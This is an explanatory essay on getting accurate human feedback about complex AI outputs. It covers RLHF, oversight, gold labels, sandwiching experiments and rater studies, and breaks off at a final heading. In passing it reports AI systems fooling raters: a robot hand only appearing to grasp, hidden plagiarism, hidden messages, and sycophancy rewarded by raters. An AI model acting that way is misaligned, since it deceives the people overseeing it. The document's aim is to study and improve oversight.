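# Getting reliable human feedback on AI outputs that are too complex to check quickly

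## What human feedback is for, and when a quick look is not enough

In the training of AI systems, human feedback means judgements that people, called raters, make about a system's outputs. Developers use these judgements to change the system or to decide whether it is fit for use. Some raters are crowd workers who compare chatbot answers for an hourly wage, and others are specialists whom a company hires to look for dangerous behaviour. Developers rely on raters because most of what makes an answer helpful or a summary fair can't be written down as a rule. A program that writes letters, for example, has no score to learn from like a chess program's wins and losses, so developers have to use people's opinions instead.

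Human feedback works well when a rater can see at a glance which of two outputs is better. But AI systems now write research reports and large pieces of software, and a rater who only glances at two of these may well prefer the worse one.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It took its modern form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them any built-in score. Three processes ran at the same time. The system acted, producing samples of behaviour. Raters watched two short clips at a time and recorded which was better, a judgement called a preference label. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these labels and gave each piece of behaviour a number, and the system adjusted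 itself to earn higher numbers. Its new behaviour then went back to the raters.

The reward model turns its numbers into predictions with one formula. If output A has score rA and output B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the model, the developers look for scores that make the raters' choices probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the next training step narrows the gap between the two scores.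 Because the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error only by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people slip even when the better clip is obvious. This accounts for carelessness but not for raters who are all misled in the same way, and training on their labels pushes the system towards whatever misled them.

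The pieces are the same for a chatbot, except that raters compare whole written answers. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. A later variant, direct preference optimization, needs the same labels but fits the system to them directly, without a separate reward model.

In 2017, human feedback was attractive because it took little human time. Raters compared clips one or two seconds long, typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison, and saw less than 1% of what the system did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known demonstration, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements. The judgements took less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's researchers also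 spent two hours writing a scoring formula for backflips by hand, but the resulting flip was clumsier.

### The assumption underneath

Those raters could recognise a backflip, though none of them could have steered the robot's joints through one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. It makes an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, because a bare "yes" gives the rater nothing to check and the rater has to work out the answer independently. The paper argues that asking the system for an explanation restores the advantage, since checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one.

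Raters had already misjudged what they saw in the 2017 experiments, when OpenAI wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They watched through a single camera, whose picture showed no depth, and the hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The training procedure had not malfunctioned. Raters approved of what they saw, and the system learned to produce more of it, without needing any intention to deceive them.

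OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that raters could estimate depth. The fix was simple and sensible, but it depended on someone noticing that the grasp was false and seeing why the raters had missed it. That is easy with a robot hand, where a second viewpoint shows whether it is holding the object, but much harder with forty paragraphs on a subject the rater has never studied.

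### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

The year before, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had named one part of this problem "scalable oversight". Its example was a robot that cleans offices. The owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so developers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot trained on that signal may do well by hiding the mess under the rug. The remedy the paper discussed at most length was to give the system the verdict from a full inspection on a small share of its attempts and let it learn which quick signals predict that verdict, and under what conditions.

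The difficulty here is that each evaluation takes hours. Amodei and colleagues more or less assumed that someone who spent those hours would reach the right answer.

Two years later, Leike and colleagues proposed a way to train systems in domains too complex for people to evaluate directly. It involved training assistants on easier tasks, using them to help people judge the next system, and repeating the process for harder tasks. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) then redefined scalable oversight as supervising a system that may be better than its human supervisors at most of the skills the work requires. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls methods of this kind amplified oversight. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind depicts the problem as two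 curves that cross when a model's ability to generate outputs overtakes people's ability to supervise them.

Both meanings are still in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets the 2016 and 2022 definitions next to each other, and adds that no documented case exists of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. (Companies do not document everything they do, so this is weaker than evidence that none has tried.)

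The difference matters to anyone paying for labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey, divides raters' failures in a similar way. It classes mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable, and a developer can expect slower, more careful work to reduce them. It calls failures fundamental when people would judge the task badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. Some tasks fall between these categories because the facts a rater needs are available in principle, but only after more research than anyone will fund. A good deal of expert work is probably like this.

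### What the system knows and the judge does not

Paul Christiano, who worked on both the 2016 and the 2017 papers, argued that a judge can be more intelligent than a system and still miss its bad actions. He called this the informed oversight problem. Some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, and intelligence does not help a judge who lacks the decisive fact. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives plagiarism as an example. Developers train a system on human novels and ask it for an original one, but the system takes an existing novel and disguises it with a simple rewriting scheme. A human judge far more intelligent than the system would see the copying at once with the two books side by side. But the judge does not know which book to compare, and a text search for matching sentences finds nothing.

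Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, states the condition more exactly. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and B(y) the reward the overseer gives it. Training pushes the system to make B(y) large. This amounts to making U(y) large only if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as the system could form, and the system may have considered things in choosing y that the overseer did not. For example, suppose a system must output part of a valid solution to a Sudoku that has many solutions. The system solves the puzzle and outputs a fragment of its solution. The overseer can also solve the puzzle but finds a different solution, so they cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any valid one.

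A comment on the Arbital page separates this case from a harder one. The Sudoku system could prove its fragment sound by revealing the rest of its solution, so the overseer need only reward it for doing so. Suppose instead the task is to draw a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in the pixels. There may be a short proof that the picture contains a message, but there is no short proof that it doesn't. Research reports contain both kinds of claim. A report can quote the passage that supports its claim about what a paper found, but it can't quote a passage to show that it hasn't left out an important contrary study.

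Christiano suggested having the system produce a second output, an account written to help the overseer. For the novel, that might be a list of the books it draws on. Training would have to reward an informative account even when it ruins the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues could not say what general form such an account should take, because it must also expose offences nobody has thought of yet. They also distinguished this problem from scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, since the overseer can still be uninformed when feedback is plentiful and easy to get.

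### What makes an output hard to check

Suppose an AI system writes a research report with 40 factual claims, two of which are false. In one, it misstates a figure from a paper it cites. In the other, it says a study established a cause, when the study's design could show only a correlation. All 40 claims sound equally confident.

Length is the first obstacle. If checking a claim against its source takes five minutes, checking the whole report takes three hours and twenty minutes. A rater with ten minutes can check two claims and, if they are chosen at random, has about a 10% chance of finding a false one. A rater with an hour can check 12 claims, which raises the chance to about 52%. Both figures assume that the rater recognises a false claim when checking it.

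That assumption is doubtful for the second false claim. A rater without training in research methods opens the study, finds that its topic and numbers match the report, and marks the claim as correct. More time does not help much, because the rater lacks expertise.

Bowman and colleagues put rough numbers on both obstacles. They gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, four of the five participants averaged 49%. In another group of five, four averaged 57% on exam questions that often called for specialist knowledge. The fifth person in each group scored 89% on the stories and 84% on the exam questions. The researchers excluded those two from their results because the experiment needed people who lacked something the model could supply. The samples are tiny, and answering questions is not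 quite the same as rating someone else's answers. Still, the spread in scores suggests that how hard an output is to check depends on the rater and the time available.

A rater may also be unable to see how an output was produced. A report looks the same whether the system read the papers it cites or only their abstracts, and whether or not it left out contrary findings it came across. The plagiarised novel is an example of this, and so, in a looser sense, is the robot hand. Websites pose a milder version of the problem, because much of what makes a site good or bad appears only when someone clicks through it. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore gives its AI raters (models that judge outputs in place of a person) a record of each site in use as well as its source code.

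Some consequences of an output also appear long after training needs a label for it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, names book summaries, complex code and weather prediction as outputs that people struggle to evaluate. A forecast can be checked against the weather only once the forecast period arrives. A security flaw in a program may go unnoticed for years, and a client who acts on the false causal claim in the 40-claim report may discover the error only when the expected effect fails to appear.

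### Where people still judge in 2026

People no longer look at most of the outputs that shape a new model. Google DeepMind explains why in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Even if good methods let people decide whether a given action is acceptable, having them do so for every action would cost too much in training and even more in deployment. Cheaper AI raters and reward models judge most outputs instead, with some loss of accuracy.

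When a program can verify the answer to a task, such as by running code against a set of tests, the program does the marking. For tasks with no such check, *PReMISE* (2026) reports that much of the evaluation is now based on rubrics (written lists of criteria), which also increasingly supply the training signal. AI feedback sometimes supplements human comparisons and sometimes replaces them, according to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026). *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) used a single AI rater instead of human annotators for all its preference data, and warns that its rubrics inherit any systematic biases that rater has.

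Developers still collect human votes in bulk when the rater's reaction is what they want to measure. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model for images based on about 5 million human comparisons, collected between April 2025 and June 2026 from the outputs of more than 100 image generators. It uses the formula from 2017. The votes train the model to judge general visual quality, while separate scores cover whether a picture contains what the user requested and whether it contains anything unwanted, which the preference model does not explicitly monitor. A quick look is enough to judge visual quality, because if people like how a picture looks, there is little else for them to be wrong about. Votes on research reports are different, because a report's truth does not depend on whether anyone likes it.

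Researchers also use human preferences to test automatic judges. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* scores its AI raters by how often they agree with human preferences between two websites, and trains a reward model on the same kind of preferences.

Company documents show a similar division of labour. In its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). For the most serious risks, it lists automated evaluations alongside slower human work: attacks by outside experts, assessments by third parties, and "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It reserves the slower human work for models that might cross a new threshold. For chemical and biological risks, it tested Opus 5 only by automated means because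 it judged the model no advance on its stronger Claude Mythos 5. One of those automated tests still used the results of 57 human participants to set its pass marks.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) says that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement". With every model generation, the outputs that people must judge get longer and more complex. A single misjudgement can also affect more outputs than it used to. A rater who misjudged a clip in 2017 added one bad label to the hundreds used to train the reward model. Now, if a person wrongly passes the 40-claim report as sound and a developer uses that verdict to tune an AI rater, the mistake can affect every report the AI rater later scores.

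## Measuring how often raters are right

To find out how often raters pass bad reports, a developer has to compare their verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts trusted enough to serve as a standard. Gold labels are expensive. It is much cheaper to have two raters judge the same outputs and count how often they agree, but high agreement doesn't show that the raters are right, because they can agree perfectly and still miss most of the flaws.

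### Why agreement is not enough

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Let po be the share of items on which the raters agree. Let pe be the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same proportions of "sound" and "flawed" verdicts at random. Then

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

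Suppose 30 of 100 research reports are flawed, and two raters flag the same six flawed reports and accept the other 94. They agree every time, so observed agreement (po) is 1. Chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or about 0.887, and kappa is (1 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 1. But the raters are right only about the 70 sound reports and the six they flagged, so their accuracy is 76%. Their catch rate, the share of flawed reports they flagged, is 20%. Someone who accepted all 100 reports without reading them would have been 70% accurate.

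Suppose two other raters each catch 80% of the flawed reports and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones, and they make their mistakes independently. Each is 87% accurate, but they agree on only 78% of the reports. Their kappa is 0.48, so a developer who hired by kappa would choose the first pair.

How often raters agree limits how accurate they can be on average. When two raters give opposite verdicts on the same report, one of them is wrong, so a pair that disagrees on 22% of reports can't average more than 89% accuracy. Low agreement is therefore a warning sign, at least for questions that have a right answer. But raters who agree often can still be wrong, because they may share a blind spot.

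Experts can miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos. The narration of one video, on cell division, placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. An AI rater caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Even accuracy misleads when flaws are rare. In the report with 40 claims, two of them false, a rater who marks every claim as correct is 95% accurate but catches neither false one. It is better to report the catch rate alongside the false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the rater wrongly flags. Similar accuracy can also hide different errors. On a deception test in the October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, committees of three people scored 46.9% and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.6%. But on the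 test's insider-trading cases, Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest messages that people had cleared, while people wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet had cleared. Sonnet also caught four deceptive messages that people missed.

### Where gold labels come from

The simplest way to measure how often raters are right is to give them a task that already has an answer key, such as an exam, and keep the key from them. This doesn't work for a new research report, which has no key, and existing keys contain mistakes. When Shi and colleagues looked for safety-related tasks to test people on, they required reference answers that were at least 90% accurate. If a key to yes-or-no questions is exactly 90% accurate, a perfect rater scores 90%. A rater who is right 80% of the time scores about 74%, provided the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the key's.

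Many tasks with good answer keys are too easy for current AI systems to be much use in studying oversight. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks, and they most often rejected them because a model already did too well. For example, their screening model scored 95.8% on a test of finding backdoors in code.

The second source is planted errors. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a method close to the 40-claim example. The researchers altered sentences from AI-written research reports, for instance by reversing cause and effect or merging separate facts into a misleading claim. They then only had to confirm that the alteration had made the claim wrong, which takes far less work than verifying a claim from scratch. They hid the altered claims, along with some well-supported ones, in batches that PhD-level specialists were checking. These known-answer claims made up 25% of each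 batch, with four unsupported claims for every supported one. Afterwards the researchers revealed them to the specialists, who confirmed their quality. OpenAI has planted bugs in code for a similar purpose.

Planting changes how common errors are. If a developer used these proportions on reports where 5% of claims are false, about 24% of the claims in each batch would be false. Raters who notice this may look harder than they would in ordinary work, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

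The planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. A research report that leaves out an important contrary study has this sort of flaw. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything. We also don't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Most tests with planted errors have this limitation, because their designers can plant only the flaws they have thought of.

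The third source is experts with more time. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) needed gold labels for 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. Three specially trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority verdict became the gold label. If each checker were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But the vote would not help if they all lacked the same piece of knowledge. For example, a vote among the 12 experts who watched the cell-division video would have produced a wrong gold label.

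Jain and colleagues reviewed some of their labels by hand and found them very accurate. They also discarded every sentence that at least one checker thought did not require assessment. This made the labels cleaner, but raters in ordinary work still have to deal with unclear cases.

Experts' labels can also be contaminated if the experts see the output of the system being tested. In the teaching-video study, one researcher set the reference scores after reading both the experts' own scores and the AI rater's comments. Measured against these references, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale after they saw the AI's scores. When Dong and colleagues used references based only on the experts' earlier, unaided scores, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. They reported both results, which is good practice, but the smaller figures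 are probably safer to use.

### Datasets with the flaws marked

Developers don't always have to make their own gold labels. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI-26, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions that experts had confirmed as correct or found to be flawed. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a mix of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Some of the flaws are mistakes that models made on questions chosen to elicit errors. Models introduced others on request, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote those. For the science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions.

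Most of the datasets also record where the error is or what is wrong, which allows a stricter test. If a rater rejects the 40-claim report because of a claim that is actually true, this counts as a catch at the level of the whole report, since the report is flawed, but the rater has found neither of the false claims. Recchia and colleagues therefore scored AI models both on whether they classified a solution correctly and on whether they identified the error that the expert had marked. One subset of the programming data contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misdescribe what is wrong with it. The same double scoring would work for human raters, who would only need to say where the flaw is.

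Building such data can mean discarding many items. Experts judged an item reliable if its question and answer choices were unambiguous and ready to use. All 190 mathematics items passed, but only 222 of 319 medicine items and 120 of 192 Lojban items did.

### A planted-error test of experts

To test whether experts notice when an AI rater is wrong, Dong and colleagues changed some of its scores by at least two points. Each of the 12 experts first scored every video alone on ten aspects of teaching, from factual accuracy to pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each aspect and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

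The researchers later threw out eight of the 34 changed scores, nearly a quarter, as invalid tests, either because viewers could not verify the error from the video or because the experts' consensus was unclear. Anyone who plants errors should therefore expect to check them.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the remaining 26 errors. Their false alarm rate, the share of the AI's correct scores that they rated 1 or 2, was 10%. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

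Raters also caught larger errors more often. The catch rate was 29% when the false score was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A researcher could therefore nearly double the catch rate by planting four-point errors instead of two-point ones, so a catch rate means little without a description of the planted errors.

Both rates also depend on the cut-off. If a rating of 3 counted as a catch, the experts would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The researchers therefore also calculated how often a randomly chosen planted error received a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, counting ties as half. The result was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, but they rarely acted on that judgment. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error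 and in 17% where it was correct.

On the 40-claim report, a rater with a 44% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate would catch an average of 0.9 of the two false claims and wrongly flag 3.8 of the 38 true ones. Fewer than one flag in five would point to a real error. The rater's accuracy would be about 88%, lower than the 95% of someone who approved every claim and caught no errors. This is only an illustration, because checking a claim is a different task from checking a score for a video, but rare flaws cause the same problem in any task.

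### Sandwiching

Gold labels can also show whether help from an AI system makes people more accurate. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design for this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts examine the result.

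Cotra's example was to have people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. Language models have learned from a great deal of medical research, but also from a great deal of nonsense. The participants would be in the position that everyone will be in if AI systems outperform the best human experts, except that in the experiment experts can still grade the answers.

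Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Consulting the model raised the participants' average accuracy from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the timed stories. The model alone scored 57% on the exam questions, or 66% with the best prompting method, and at most 67% on the stories. Published estimates of expert performance were 90% on the exam questions and about 94% on the stories.

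This was encouraging at the time, because people working with an unreliable model had done better than either the model or people alone. But the test was lenient in that the researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, which let participants learn which tactics worked. People supervising a system on questions without known answers can't learn this way. Participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

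Participants said they had cross-examined the model, for example by asking about each answer choice separately and restarting the conversation in between. If this raised their scores, the method might keep working with stronger models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) checked the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they sent no messages. Each extra message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared in a replication by Bowman's team with a stronger model, though not in the questions about stories.

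Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and otherwise gone along with the model. A rough calculation is consistent with this. The questions had four choices, so a person who scores 57% unaided could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If that person instead accepts the model's answers on the other 57% of the questions, and the model is right 57% of the time, they would score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 75%, which is what the participants scored.

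The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions people can't answer as on the others, when it is probably less accurate. The transcripts are also inconclusive. People may talk longer about harder questions, in which case longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if talking helped. Still, simple deference could explain much of the gain, and researchers have to rule it out before crediting cross-examination.

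In a follow-up experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions that participants probably could not answer without help. Participants who chatted with the model scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%.

The distinction matters more as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, argues that people's advantage came partly from knowledge the model lacked, and that this advantage shrinks as models learn more. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the person in the calculation above would raise the score only to about 97%. They would accept every mistake the model makes on questions they don't know the answer to.

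### How accurate unassisted raters are

Three recent studies tested people working without AI help and compared them with an AI system on the same items. Jain and colleagues had 475 people judge whether sentences from chatbot answers were accurate. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave more than 420 people hard questions from nine existing datasets and compared them with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Shi and colleagues used eight datasets related to AI safety. All three studies recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and none selected people for expertise in the subject. Separately, all three tested ways of assisting people or combining their verdicts with an AI's.

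| Study and task | One rater | Majority vote | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: accuracy of chatbot sentences | 75.1% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Xu and colleagues: all datasets below except SimpleQA | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| FACTS Search (questions that need web research) | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning tasks) | 24.0% | 29.7% | 61.6% |
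| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (detecting sabotage by AI agents) | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (detecting deception) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
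| Shi and colleagues: safety tasks | – | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The AI system was ahead almost everywhere. The exception in Xu and colleagues' data is Hidden Agenda, where the majority vote led by 1.7 points, or one item out of 60.

For the last row, Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which people and models could both contribute, so they looked for datasets where their screening model scored below 70%. This excluded many tasks that AI does well, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary people nearly match AI systems at safety work. Jain and colleagues sampled sentences from real use of the chatbot, and the AI led the majority vote by seven points. Those sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, however, and the errors of newer systems may be harder to spot.

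The averages also cover very different tasks. In Shi and colleagues' study, committees of three people scored 84.7% at deciding whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it as unsafe, compared with 78.3% for Sonnet. On questions about when the law or medicine treats groups of people differently, the committees scored 37.9% and Sonnet scored 84.5%, though there were only 58 such questions. A developer can't use a figure from this table to predict how well raters will judge research reports. The fact-checking rows are probably the closest match, but those raters checked a single sentence or question, not forty claims. Xu and colleagues add that experts might do much better than their raters on the science and academic questions.

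Some of the differences between human scores come from how many ratings researchers combine for each item. A majority vote usually gets more accurate as the panel grows. If each person is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of three people is right 65% of the time and a vote of seven is right 71% of the time. The panels in the table averaged 5.5 ratings per item for Jain and colleagues and about three for the other two studies. Shi and colleagues at first compared panels of different sizes by mistake. Leftover ratings from an earlier round had given their unassisted group about seven votes per question on one dataset, while the assisted groups had about three, so assistance seemed to make people less accurate. They found the error and removed the extra ratings.

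The researchers caught another problem on a dataset that asked for four true-or-false verdicts at a time. Their software silently dropped any answer in an unexpected format. It discarded 26% of the unassisted answers but less than 0.1% from one assisted group, whose screen allowed only certain formats. This difference in discarded answers had produced most of that group's apparent advantage.

### How many flawed items a test needs

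Suppose a developer expects raters to catch about 40% of flawed outputs and wants to know the true figure to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected catch rate and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.4 and d = 0.1, n is about 92. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many, about 369.

Only flawed items count towards this number. If the developer relies on naturally occurring errors, and two claims in every 40 are false, then finding 92 false claims means checking about 1,840 claims, or 46 reports. At five minutes per claim, an expert would need about 153 hours to produce the gold labels before the raters could be tested. The main reason to plant errors is to avoid this work. The developer also needs about 138 sound items to measure a false alarm rate of 10% to within 5 points.

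Extra ratings of the same items don't make up for having too few items. The 12 experts in the teaching-video study gave 312 verdicts on the 26 planted errors. If all 312 were independent, the margin of error on the 44% catch rate would be about 5.5 points. But when one expert misses an error, the others are likely to miss it too. If the experts always agreed, there would in effect be only 26 observations, and the margin would be 19 points. The real margin is probably between the two.

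Comparing two groups of raters takes even more items. If the groups judge different items, a developer needs about 385 flawed items per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new tool raises the catch rate from 40% to 50%.

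## What raters reward when they cannot tell, and what training does with it

A rater who can't tell which of two reports is more accurate still has to pick one, and often chooses based on something easier to see, such as how confident the writing sounds. Many raters rely on the same features, so a system trained on their labels learns to produce them. If each rater relied on a different feature, their mistakes would mostly cancel out.

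### Cues that stand in for correctness

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, some asking for an authoritative or a cautious tone and others for complex or simple language. Crowd workers marked each output for errors, and separate groups rated its quality and its tone. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 outputs more carefully themselves. The table shows how often the crowd workers and the researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

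| Style instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers flagged assertive outputs least often and cautious ones most often, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive outputs. Each of the researchers' figures rests on only about 60 outputs, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly chance. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd workers reported, though they rated complex outputs slightly higher for quality.

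Lack of time probably explains much of this. The instructions told crowd workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but at the rates they were paid, they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two outputs. Their judgments on one question also seem to have affected their answers to the next. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer under the wrong prompt. Crowd workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the prompt. When they gave a single score for overall quality, factual errors lowered it much less than refusals did.

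Length is another cue. In the same study, raters preferred longer answers up to the point where the answers began to repeat themselves.

Raters also reward agreement with the user. Sycophancy is when a model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. Using only these features, the researchers predicted 71.3% of raters' choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Each feature alone made a difference of at most about six percentage points to an answer's chance of being preferred.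 Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues compared persuasive wrong answers with correct ones, using prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the convincing wrong answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Since the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, the wrong answers they chose had won by persuasion rather than flattery.

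The researchers used a reward model to pick each wrong answer from 4,096 attempts, which gave those answers an unusual advantage and made the test harsher than an ordinary comparison. But training also searches for high-scoring answers, so the test may fairly represent what raters face later in training.

### What newer studies find

The models in those experiments are now obsolete, but raters still seem to rely on the same cues. *Style over Substance* (2026) used simple predictors to predict human preferences between AI-written descriptions of emotions, without giving them the text. A predictor given only the descriptions' lengths scored 56.1, where guessing would score about 50. One given only which model had written each description scored 65.5, roughly as well as AI raters that read the text. The study attributes this to style, which reveals which model wrote a description. Comparing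 only descriptions of equal length, a common precaution, therefore made little difference.

The AI raters had learned the same shortcut. When people preferred the description from the generally less popular model, the AI raters still favoured the more popular model 63–80% of the time. They scored between 20 and 42 on these pairs, well below what guessing would score. Some of this apparent preference for style could still be a preference for quality, because a model with a recognisable style may also write better descriptions.

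People can also prefer one source overall without finding it more accurate. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed with an AI's comments on individual sentences about as often as with a human's. Overall, though, 43.9% preferred the AI's set of comments and 23.4% preferred the human's. The study attributes the gap to style and structure. But it measured accuracy by participants' agreement, so one set could have been better in ways they did not notice.

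Researchers are now studying which stage of training causes sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families. The base models among them, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, whereas every version with later training did drop answers. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

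This suggests that training after the base stage contributes to the behavior, but it doesn't single out preference labels as the cause. Developers usually first train a model to imitate example conversations, and that step could also teach it to give in under pressure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) write in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research in this area doesn't measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The studies show that models change their answers under pressure, but they provide less evidence about what raters see in such answers and why they prefer them.

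### Why more labels do not cancel a shared mistake

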